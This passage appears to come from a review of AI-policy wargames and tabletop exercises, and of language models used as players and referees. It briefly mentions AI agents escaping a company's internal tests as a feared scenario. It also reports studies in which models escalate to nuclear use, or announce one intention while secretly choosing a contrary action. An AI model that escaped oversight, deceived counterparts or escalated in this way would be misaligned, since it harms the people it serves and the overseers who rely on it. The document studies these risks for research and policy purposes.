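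The same disagreement separated the two American governments in Kwa's games, but in Two Moonshots it appeared among people at a single table. This is useful to know because such a committee would have to settle the disagreement before it could agree on anything else. But the exercise can't show what a real committee would decide, because its recommendation would depend on which view the president's appointees held.

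Viral Uplift is a larger series, with ten runs and 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They also debated how to deter an attack and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

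The players gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. This is one of the more convincing wishes in the series because it depends little on the scenario. A country with good surveillance will also notice natural outbreaks sooner, so the investment could be useful even if no one ever uses AI to make a virus. The case for restricting AI models depends much more on whether AI changes the threat, which the players couldn't establish through discussion.

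RAND has also played scenarios about the economy. Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, combine 26 runs of Economic Crisis and of Business and Civil Society, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every run, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job and overwhelm the existing safety nets. (Girven also named a scenario called Cyber Surprise among those due for a report.)

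The report's main message is that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". Supporting that claim requires evidence about how fast companies adopt AI and how quickly the government can pay benefits or retrain people. The players may have known a good deal about both, but the organisers gave them a scenario in which advanced AI severely disrupts the economy, so their agreement that this could happen isn't a separate reason to expect it. Their ideas about which programmes would fail first, and why, would be more useful, because an economist could check them against past recessions.

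### FlowGPT in three European governments

RAND's European branch worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, to bring the method to Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as members of the cabinet. The three sessions together involved 45 to 60 officials, compared with the 17 current or former officials who played Robot Insurgency.

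The crisis involved FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had funded and publicly praised. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, ministers could pressure the developer, but this meant admitting they had backed a dangerous product and harming a company they considered a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to judge the danger, so they depended on the developer's assessment.

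In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available. Anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, so ministers could no longer limit the damage by pressuring one company.

The two turns together test the players' plans. Restricting access to FlowGPT may help in the first turn, but criminals can switch to the other model in the second, while protecting hospitals and power stations helps in both. An official who had relied entirely on restricting access would discover the weakness of that plan during the session, without the facilitator having to rule on whether it worked.

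Participants asked for several things:

- thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis
- regular reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attacks
- independent experts who can evaluate AI models
- specific advice for the organisations most at risk, which they found more useful than general warnings or silence
- international arrangements that can start working quickly
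- a regular flow of information from AI developers, with public funding and government contracts as leverage

The request for thresholds is based on the sessions, in which officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. A threshold agreed beforehand would have shortened the argument, but it might have led them to the wrong conclusion. If the threshold were a certain number of attacks per week, for instance, one attack on a major hospital network might not reach it.

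The idea of using public money as leverage is harder to reconcile with the rest of the exercise, because the government in the scenario had already funded the developer and this made ministers more reluctant to act. Funding could still help if the contract required the company to share information from the start. The lesson is probably to put such terms in the contract, since a government that first considers its leverage during a crisis will be risking its own investment.

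### From what players want to what governments need

Smith and colleagues cautiously write that the capabilities on their list "may be worthy" of investment and that the list isn't exhaustive. But a busy reader who sees experienced officials call a capability crucial will easily conclude that the government needs it. That follows only if the crisis is reasonably likely, the government doesn't already have the capability, and the capability would work and be worth more than whatever else the money could buy. Officials can contribute knowledge on these points, especially about what their agencies lack. But the exercise gives them no budget, so they can ask for secure telephones, backup power and a new analysis centre without choosing between them.

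The organisers also write the problem into the scenario. In each of these exercises, they left players uncertain about something important, and the players asked for a way to find out.

| Exercise | What players didn't know | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 cyber exercises | How vulnerable American networks were | A national risk assessment |
| Robot Insurgency | Who had launched the attack | Fast and reliable attribution |
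| Two Moonshots | Whether the claims about AGI were true | The capacity to assess AI progress at home and abroad |
| FlowGPT | How dangerous the model was | Independent experts to evaluate it |

Four sets of players in different decades and countries wanted better technical information. This is weaker support for giving governments more of their own experts than it looks, because almost anyone who has to make a decision without a vital fact will ask for it. RAND also helped to design all four exercises, and one of its partners in Europe was an institute whose job is to evaluate AI models.

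The conclusion that the government should hire AI experts may still be right. Robot Insurgency players said that most people with AI expertise work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. Researchers can check these claims by counting specialists and reading the relevant laws. If the claims are true, they are a better argument for hiring experts than the number of groups that asked for them.

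Players also react to the options they are given. In 1995, participants broadly agreed that drastic steps such as shutting down an infrastructure wouldn't be an effective defence, and some doubted that a shutdown was even possible during a crisis. In 2025, all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down vulnerable systems, although they too doubted that the government could. In the later scenario, machines were killing people, which may be a good reason for the change. But the scenario's outline also had the government considering shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents, so the idea was already part of the exercise.

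RAND also adjusted Robot Insurgency between runs. A note in the report mentions small changes to the scenario and the courses of action to sharpen the discussion in light of earlier runs. This is sensible if the goal is a better discussion. But if the first group spent an hour on attribution and the organisers then made it more prominent, the second group's interest in it would be partly due to the first group's. The report doesn't specify the changes, so readers can't tell which of the points raised in "all exercises" came up independently.

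Smith and colleagues present their findings as an initial view and plan several extensions. In future runs, players might start with the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or face the same attack after the country has invested in protecting its infrastructure. If groups with fast attribution still can't agree on a response, attribution was less of an obstacle than the first groups believed. The organisers would have to decide how well the new capability works. If they assume that attribution takes an hour and is always correct, the run can show what officials would do with the answer, but engineers would still have to find out whether such attribution is possible.

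Another option is to give officials a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it. This may be the most promising option because it uses what officials know best. Someone who has worked at the Treasury can point out that the playbook relies on a power the department doesn't have, or that an office it names can't be reached at night. Such mistakes are worth correcting however unlikely the scenario is.

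RAND also wants to compare many runs of the same scenario to judge which policies are best, and then to look for needs that recur across scenarios. More runs would show which reactions are typical and which came from one talkative group, but they wouldn't correct for how the scenario itself shapes those reactions. If the briefing always leaves out the attacker's identity, every group will want to know it. Comparing scenarios is more informative, if they differ in what the players know and not just in the type of disaster. RAND could include one in which officials have excellent technical information but still face a hard choice.

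Robot Insurgency players wanted a way to turn off selected machines quickly, but making this a workable policy was hard. Some suggested building switches physically into the machines, since a compromised machine might not obey a remote command. When two groups worked backwards to how the government would introduce such switches, they raised concerns about security and civil rights, and wondered how officials could work with so many manufacturers, some of them abroad. The idea also has supporters in Congress. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report on crisis planning at AI companies, describes a proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI that has support from both parties and some of the industry. Experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems.

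### The companies' own exercises

Futurism's story about OpenAI's war games is based on Curi's article. According to Curi, the executives involved think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. The attack could come from a criminal who misuses a public model or from AI agents that escape from a company's internal tests. Many people in the industry told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

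The planners are as interested in the politics as in the attack. They expected Democrats to be stronger after the November midterm elections, and they assume the party would try to shut AI down quickly but would struggle to do so. Congress might not understand the technology, a sudden halt could damage an economy that depends heavily on AI investment, and anyone can already download open-weight models. Wilkins connects the planning to public opinion, citing a *Wall Street Journal* poll from September in which 63% of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development.

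Curi doesn't describe the rules of these exercises, who plays in them or what happened in any run. OpenAI's statement about its exercises doesn't mention a public revolt, and Anthropic declined to comment. The reports are good evidence that executives are worried about a backlash, but no evidence of how the public or Congress would react to a disaster.

The companies can use the results to prepare their case to the government. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". Executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the policies that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. RAND expects AI policy to develop through crises, so it publishes lists of things the government could prepare. The companies seem to have reached a similar view.

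Lawson considers this a familiar pattern from thirty years of debate about cyberattacks. Someone presents a catastrophe as inevitable and predicts that Washington will act only afterward, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. The media then treat important people's rehearsals for it as evidence that it is coming. Lawson's main example is RAND's own series of cyber exercises from the 1990s, whose scenarios included devastating Iranian cyberattacks. By October, cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses in the war that began in 2026.

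The example shows how badly a scenario can mislead people who read it as a forecast, even though RAND offered this one as a way to think about vulnerabilities. Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is worthwhile. A company's interest in a scenario doesn't make the scenario false, but it does affect what the company will learn. Executives who rehearse the aftermath of an attack will learn what they need to protect their business and explain themselves to Congress. The officials who played the FlowGPT scenario, by contrast, wanted an account of the model's risks that didn't require them to trust the developer.

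## Games run as experiments

RAND plans to give some future Robot Insurgency groups the ability to identify the attacker quickly. With a few changes, this could become an experiment. RAND would run the same scenario with 40 groups, randomly give 20 of them this ability, and decide beforehand to count how many groups in each half agree on a response. A large difference between the two halves would be good evidence that identifying the attacker quickly caused it. Most of the games described so far can't support a claim about cause and effect. RAND's two Cold War Games, for example, differed in too many ways to show why they ended so differently.

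### What an experiment requires

The organisers vary one condition between teams and assign it at random, because if teams chose their own version, the cautious ones might all choose the same one. Apart from that condition, every team has to hear the same scenario in the same words, or a livelier briefing might explain the result. Many teams have to play, because any one team may be unusually bold or follow one persuasive member.

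The organisers also have to define the outcome before anyone plays. Suppose they compare two groups of teams on 21 actions and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each. If the actions are independent, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. If they pick the most striking difference afterwards, it will often be due to chance.

Each team counts as one observation, because its members discuss the problem together and submit a single plan. A game with 200 players in teams of five therefore provides only 40 observations.

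Few games meet this standard. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) write that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed lacked adequate statistics, enough control runs or a proper account of errors and biases. They attribute the small numbers of runs to limits on money and people.

### Twenty games per variant

Suppose the organisers of a game like Intelligence Rising want to know whether a secure back channel between Washington and Beijing helps teams agree on a pause. In truth, 80% of games with the channel would produce a pause, against 40% of games without it. The organisers accept the usual 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one this large, which statisticians call 80% power. A standard approximation for the number of games per variant is:

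*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.4)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.16 ≈ 20

The 1.96 comes from the error rate and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The organisers therefore need 40 games to answer one question. At five hours each, the games take 200 hours, about as much play as all 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which took almost four years. The experiment also needs 400 people, with ten players per game and nobody playing twice.

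Smaller differences cost far more, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Share of games with a pause | Games per variant | Games in all | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 190 | 950 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 770 | 3,850 |

A government might well care about a measure that raises the chance of a pause from 40% to 50%, but detecting a difference that small would take more five-hour games than anyone is likely to run.

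### What the organisers give up

Organisers who want this many results have to make the game shorter and simpler. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, describe a "trilemma" between analytical utility, realism and keeping players engaged. Improving one usually weakens another.

Games run as experiments usually give players a fixed list of moves instead of letting them invent their own. If 40 teams invent their own moves, they may produce 40 different plans, and someone then has to decide which ones count as the same. A fixed list avoids this, but it prevents players from coming up with options the designer didn't think of. Reddie and colleagues point out that more options generally require a larger sample, so the list also has to be fairly short.

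Long games cause a similar problem. If actions have consequences, one team may be at war after two turns while another is signing a treaty, so their third-turn decisions are responses to different situations. Experimenters therefore often write the later events and the opponent's behaviour in advance. Because no team's moves then affect another's, many teams can play at once.

Facilitators also can't improvise in a game run as an experiment. In one Intelligence Rising game, whose players wrote an account of it, the facilitator mentioned to a player that other countries would accept a military attack on Alphabet. If facilitators made a few remarks like that in only one variant of an experiment, the remarks could account for the whole difference in results between variants. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) describes a game in which facilitators read from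 a script, keep to a strict schedule and may not add any information.

If a designer simplifies a game too much, players may get bored and choose carelessly, and they also fill gaps with what they already know. While building SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation, Reddie and colleagues found that players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia, though nothing on the board identified it.

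### An AI weapon near Taiwan

The experiment closest to AI governance concerns a single AI weapon during one week of crisis. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts from government, the military, the intelligence services and universities, and divided them into 48 teams. (The conference version covers 107 experts.) Each team acted as deputy cabinet officials advising the US president in a fictional crisis in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and have fired on one of its helicopters. The commander wants permission to switch on a new AI defence system, which can choose targets and, if allowed, fire without human approval.

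In the first move, teams chose from seven rules of engagement, such as holding fire unless fired upon or letting the AI choose targets while a human fires. The organisers randomly varied how often the system had judged threats correctly in tests (70–85% or 95–99% of the time) and how much training its crew had (basic or extensive).

In the second move, every team was told that the president had used the system, whatever the team had recommended, and that it had caused heavy casualties among the Chinese militia. The organisers then randomly varied China's posture. Some teams learned that Xi Jinping had secretly called the moment ripe for taking Taiwan, and that China was claiming control of the surrounding sea and air. The others learned that China had condemned the attack but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn. Teams chose their response from 14 options, including diplomacy,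 sanctions, cyber operations and an attack.

China's posture affected what teams did. The accuracy of the AI and the training of its crew had no detectable effect.

The effects the experiment didn't find are more interesting for AI governance than the ones it did. If officials don't care whether an AI weapon misjudges one threat in four or one in forty, publishing better test results won't make them more careful. But the experiment was too small to show that accuracy doesn't matter to them. If the 48 teams were evenly divided, each comparison set 24 teams against 24. If higher accuracy raised the share of teams willing to use the AI from 50% to 70%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. It could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 85%. The players may also have overlooked a line about accuracy in a long briefing,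 as a busy official might.

The evidence for an effect of China's posture is stronger, but the effect is less surprising. The organisers changed Xi's intentions, China's legal claims and the position of the boats between the two versions, so the experiment can't show which of these changes the teams reacted to.

The researchers also found that 94% of the teams that acted aggressively in the first move also did so in the second, compared with 65% of the teams that started with de-escalation. This suggests that some teams are more hawkish than others, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions from only two or three teams. However, the researchers classified 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare groups of players.

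### The same game with simulated teams

Lamparth and colleagues then ran the game with three now-outdated OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A single model wrote an entire team's conversation and then chose the team's actions. Each configuration covered 80 games, ten for each combination of conditions.

The three models reacted to the conditions much as the experts had, except that GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. They matched the experts less closely in how often they chose individual actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. These counts probably overstate the similarity, because a moderate difference is easy to miss with only 48 human teams. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the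 AI weapon choose targets.

The simulated teams also argued less. Their members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. The researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another, but this made no significant difference to the models' choices. The models were not imitating the people described in their instructions, so they could not have shown how a hawkish committee would choose differently from a dovish one.

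### Breaking into the enemy's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a larger experiment, the International Crisis War Game, which 580 people played in 115 teams in the United States, Norway, Thailand, Argentina and online. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour, "Other State", has seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invades and prepares its nuclear weapons. The two scenarios together took about three hours. Teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a short plan, and nobody adjudicated the results.

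The organisers randomly chose which teams had an exploit, a way to hack into the neighbour's nuclear command network and temporarily prevent a launch. They also randomly chose which teams learned that their own network had the same weakness.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 11% |
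| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, the weakness mostly made players more careful, and many said so in surveys afterwards. Many scholars had expected it to be the greater danger, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might use them first. All of the roughly nine or ten teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. Half of all teams had one, so if it had made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 500 or less. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. In the first scenario, about 40% of teams with an exploit put their forces on alert, against 28% of the rest, but if the groups were about the same size, a gap like that would appear by chance about one time in five.

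The weakness did have one worrying effect, as some teams responded by giving junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons or by automating the decision. The organisers had written plans and surveys as well as the ticked boxes, so they could see that players meant this as protection against hacking.

The organisers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. They reasoned that if even this made no difference, a weaker exploit wouldn't either. But it did make a difference, so the choice is now a weakness of the study, because a realistic exploit might not tempt anyone. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. This makes the two groups harder to compare, but it is also one of the study's best findings, since these players evidently assumed that a modern state could hack its enemy's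 nuclear command. The organisers could see this only because they had left room for free text beside the fixed list.

### The case for games as a research method

Researchers could ask the same questions in a survey, which is much cheaper, but Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that games have greater ecological validity, meaning that people behave more as they would in real life. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, summarises their four reasons: games absorb players more than other methods do, elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than ordinary survey samples do, players deliberate with one another as officials do, and players face the consequences of their own decisions.

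There is some evidence that a study's format affects its results. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, studied whether having nuclear weapons with special effects, such as a low explosive yield, makes escalation more likely. It did in a survey experiment, but the effect was weaker when people played the game SIGNAL. This doesn't prove that the game was closer to the truth, since nobody knows what real leaders would do.

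The experiments give up some of the features the argument relies on. In the Taiwan game, the president uses the weapon even if the team advised against it, and in the International Crisis War Game, the second scenario does not depend on what the team did in the first. Neither game has a live opponent. Players still deliberate, and many have relevant experience, but they never see the consequences of their decisions. Intelligence Rising has live opponents and shows players the consequences of their decisions, but it lacks experimental controls. For now, researchers who want to learn about cause and effect have to study something closer to group deliberation than to competition between rivals.

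Tecott doubts that even an absorbing game comes close enough to reality when the real decision could destroy cities. She also sees a tension in Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' advice to use games to explain behaviour but not to predict it, since a tested explanation should improve predictions. She thinks many runs of a well-designed experiment should shift a researcher's estimate of what causes what, and this seems right. The International Crisis War Game should make people somewhat more worried about governments that are confident in their cyber weapons, but its 21% figure is not an estimate of how often such a government would start a nuclear war.

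### Students or officials?

Students are much easier to recruit than senior officials, so it would be useful to know whether they play differently. In the International Crisis War Game, 56% of players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 18% were students or at the start of their careers. Schneider and colleagues mention that nuclear experts, cyber experts, students and other citizens all used the exploit, but they leave a proper comparison to future work. Reddie and colleagues describe another game about cyber escalation that had more than 250 players, including students, officials, officers and company employees. There seems to be no published study that compares teams of students with teams of officials in the same crisis, so the claim that elite players make a game more realistic is plausible but largely untested.

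Whether the difference between students and officials matters depends on the research question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students attack in 60% of games when an AI adviser recommends it and in 40% when there is no adviser, while officials attack in 40% and 20%. A study of students would overestimate how often officials attack but correctly estimate the adviser's effect at 20 percentage points. If officials instead attacked in 20% of games with or without the adviser, because they had learned to distrust confident advisers, the same study would find an effect that doesn't exist among officials.

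Checking for this takes many games. If a back channel raises agreement on a pause from 40% to 80% among students but leaves officials at 40%, detecting that the two groups respond differently takes about 43 games for each combination of players and variant, or 172 in all, compared with 40 to find the effect among students alone. Organisers also can't assign experience at random. Officials are older than students and have risen through institutions that may reward caution, so a difference between the groups wouldn't necessarily come from what officials know.

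A sensible compromise is to test the instructions and the list of actions on students, then reserve the officials' limited time for questions that depend on how their institutions work. For AGI, it is less clear who counts as experienced. A former deputy secretary knows how a crisis committee works but has never dealt with a machine that can do the committee's job. A machine learning student may understand better what such a machine could do.

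### What one run of each variant can teach

Most organisers will never play 40 games, but they can still learn something from playing one game with a back channel and one without. If the true rates of getting a pause are 80% with the channel and 40% without it, the chance of getting a pause only in the game with the channel is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. If the channel makes no difference and both rates are 60%, the same result appears 24% of the time. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now favour the first by two to one, which is enough to justify looking further but not enough to justify building the channel.

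Even this assumes that the two runs differed only in the channel. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game at George Mason University in which one team of people and one AI team each acted as the US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. The people playing China responded to each team separately, turn by turn. After the first turn, the two teams could therefore be dealing with different crises, and a later difference between the teams might have come from how China's players responded.

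A single run is better at showing that something can happen. If one leading team delays its AI over a safety concern, the claim that no team ever will is false. The reasons players give can also be useful. After playing Plan A and Optimal China, for example, Kwa explained why China has much less leverage than the United States. Other people can check that reasoning without playing again. Designers also often learn from a first run that players misunderstood a rule or wanted an option that wasn't on the list, and it is much better to find this out before 400 people have played.

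One or two runs can also suggest what to vary next. League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. The crisis twice ended without war, even after one side had received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. They propose a few hundred more runs with the same model and scenario, in which some players receive a goal and others set their own. Similarly, removing the victory conditions from half of the Intelligence Rising games could help show how much of the racing comes from the promise of a win.

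## Language models as players and referees

Human players would need about 3,850 hours of play to find out whether a back channel raises the chance of a pause from 40% to 50%. League and Dawson expect AI players to complete hundreds of games in hours, so language models might finish the same experiment in a day or two. The models would also write down a reason for every move, and the organisers could change one sentence of the scenario and run it again. But the results would describe how language models play, and more runs wouldn't show whether governments and companies would act the same way.

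The usual complaint about games with human players is that they take too much money and time. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls military games costly and opaque. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, by Sentinel, a team that prepares for global emergencies, lists the problems with one human-run game about rival AGI projects. The organisers spent about a month of working time on rules and printouts. They had no expert to play the Chinese government, players forgot important possibilities, and changing the starting situation or the speed of AI progress took effort. Sentinel hopes AI will allow five to 100 times as many serious games.

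### Four different jobs

A language model can play a role, judge what the players' actions achieve, write injects or summarise the lessons. These jobs need different checks. An organiser can read an inject before using it and discard it if it doesn't make sense. Anyone with the transcript can check a summary against it, but they may easily miss that the summary leaves out the one team that disagreed. A ruling is harder to check because nobody knows what would really have happened. To check a simulated player, the organisers need to know how people in that job behave, which usually means having some of those people play the game.

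*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and classifies the games partly by how much creativity they allow players and adjudicators. Older software mostly needed a fixed list of moves. Language models can handle free-form actions, so organisers of AI governance games are interested in them, but games that allow such actions are also the hardest to check. If one model both plays and referees, the same bias can affect both its moves and its rulings. For example, a model that overestimates how well threats work would make more of them and then rule that they had succeeded.

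Organisers can avoid some of this by keeping people as the players. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a game for students in which language models help write detailed scenarios and speed up adjudication. The college was inspired by "free Kriegsspiel", a 19th-century practice in which an experienced umpire decided results instead of looking them up in tables.

### Snow Globe

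In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, a system for open-ended games in which AI, people or both can carry out each stage. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the system's design and a trial of it on a tabletop exercise about an AI incident.

The organisers first write a scenario and a short description of each simulated persona, which becomes part of the model's prompt. They can draw on a database of 496 historical crises for the scenario. A player, human or simulated, then describes a move in ordinary words, and the system generates a response and can add an inject based on the move. This repeats until the game ends, after which a model can evaluate the outcome. The organisers can also run the game repeatedly without people.

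*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that In-Q-Tel ran with the CIA's digital innovation directorate. In a trial with Mistral 7B, a small model that ran on In-Q-Tel's own computers, participants used their AI assistants like search engines and became frustrated when the model didn't know about current events. The organisers had also tried to tailor an assistant to each person's stated preferences, but the assistants were surprisingly alike.

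For the first full game, in April 2025, they switched to the larger GPT-4o, wrote a user guide and offered six ready-made personas, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician. Six people worked with their assistants and one another on a response to a crisis between countries with fictional names. Participants rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered, and everyone who answered agreed that it "seemed accurate".

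Probably only four of the six people answered the survey, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. The game had no group without assistants, so it can't show that the assistants improved anyone's decisions. An answer that seems accurate may also be wrong, and only one participant, who had much more experience of writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

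Brennan and colleagues consider a model's tendency to make things up an advantage in a game, because play requires blending real facts with a fictional world. This tendency does help when the model has to describe an invented country's foreign policy. But if an assistant in an AI governance game invents a power to seize data centres and attributes it to a real American law, a team may build its plan on that power, and an official may leave the game believing that it exists.

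For organisers who want simulated players, the most useful result is that the choice of model can affect how those players behave. In testing, Mistral 7B often drifted towards negotiation even when its persona called for something else, and GPT-3.5 did so less often. An organiser who used only Mistral 7B might have concluded that the crisis itself favoured diplomacy.

### Sentinel's forecaster and game master

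Sentinel's tool, grim, is a Telegram bot that accepts three kinds of message. Users send an ACTION message to attempt something, which advances the game's clock. They send INFO to ask for something they would already know in the scenario, and FEED to supply a fact they want the game to assume.

When a user sends an action, a "Forecaster" model lists possible outcomes and assigns each a probability. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, and a "Game Master" model turns it into the next part of the story. In an invented example, a user publishes an open letter asking three AI companies to pause. The Forecaster assigns a 60% chance that they ignore it, 30% that one agrees to talk and 10% that a regulator opens an inquiry. If the program draws 74 out of 100, one company agrees to talk, and the Game Master writes the company's reply and the press coverage.

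This separates the judgement of what is likely from the storytelling. When a facilitator simply announces that a company has agreed to talk, others can't tell whether the facilitator thought the chance of this was 30% or 90%. With grim, the organisers can look at the weights and dispute them.

However, the weights are still a model's estimates, and errors in them compound over a game. Suppose a plan works only if four actions in a row succeed. If the Forecaster gives each a 50% chance, the plan succeeds in about 6% of games. If the realistic figure is 30%, the plan should succeed in less than 1%. Running the game a thousand times would estimate the 6% more precisely but would not correct the error.

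The people who tried grim played as themselves and learned mainly about their own readiness. They often began by making sure that they and their families were safe, so they now recommend storing food, packing an emergency bag and deciding in advance what to do with one's money. They found that early moves varied more with more players. One liked to issue a public warning and build a group around the problem, while another wanted to know what heads of state and billionaires were saying. Guests sometimes knew people the team could not have reached quickly in a real emergency. The players also worried that a powerful AI could make communication unreliable, and discussed backup networks.

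These lessons hardly depend on the Forecaster's accuracy. For example, a team can check its contacts to see whether it has a way to reach the World Health Organization, whatever the odds in the game were.

### Do language models escalate?

The best-known claim about simulated players is that they start wars. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models, all now obsolete, ran countries in a wargame with a fixed list of actions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of a model's answers. This suggests that such training affects escalation,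 but one model isn't enough to establish it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could contradict the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. According to League and Dawson, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

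Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games where the scenario had no deadline and lost all three where it had one. This suggests that deadlines may have affected the results, but even if they made no difference, three wins and three losses would split this cleanly, in either direction, one time in ten. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, so something else in those crises may have mattered.

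League and Dawson's models avoided war until one side received an explicit goal. League and Dawson therefore suspect that escalation comes from the goal in the game and not from a disposition of the models. But their players also described moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered. In April 2026, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had proposed a third explanation in *War on the Rocks*, that models learn from texts about nuclear war that contain much more about coercion than about backing down.

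A game with human opponents gave nearly the opposite result to Payne's. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other officers. Over five turns, Russia defended a drilling platform in Norwegian waters with armed coast guard ships, an export ban, staged media footage and an invented legal claim. It kept the pressure below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. Wolfe considers the prompt's explicit penalty for escalation a likely reason, and also suggests that models learn a measured, consensus style from their training text. An opposing explanation is that the training text makes models aggressive. Neither explanation deserves much weight without an experiment that varies the training.

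The language of a prompt can affect what a model decides. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) wrote nine rounds of a worsening crisis in advance and asked nine models for only the final move, so that earlier choices couldn't affect the result. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. It also cites earlier work finding that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes what models decide.

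An escalation rate therefore applies only to the particular model, goal, list of moves and wording tested. The same must be true of simulated games about AI governance. A simulated laboratory prompted to win the race to AGI will probably race, and the organisers will learn little about real laboratories. Intelligence Rising has the same problem with its victory conditions, but its human players sometimes ignored them.

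### Five ways a simulated game can fail

*AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin and Riedl, 2026) names five failure modes for open-ended games that use language models. The table illustrates each with an invented example from AI governance.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A ministry that already wants to nationalise a laboratory adjusts the prompts until nationalisation works, then presents its policy as the result of 500 games |
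| Adjudication opacity | The referee model rules that inspections of data centres fail. It gives a reason, but nobody can tell whether that reason produced the ruling |
| Role collapse | The players for Washington, Beijing and an AI company all begin to reason like the same careful policy analyst |
| Escalation through adjudication | Two governments exchange mild warnings about chip exports, and the referee describes each warning as a humiliation that demands a reply |
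| Failure of strategic imagination | Every run ends in a race or a summit, and in none of them do electricians refuse to connect a new data centre |

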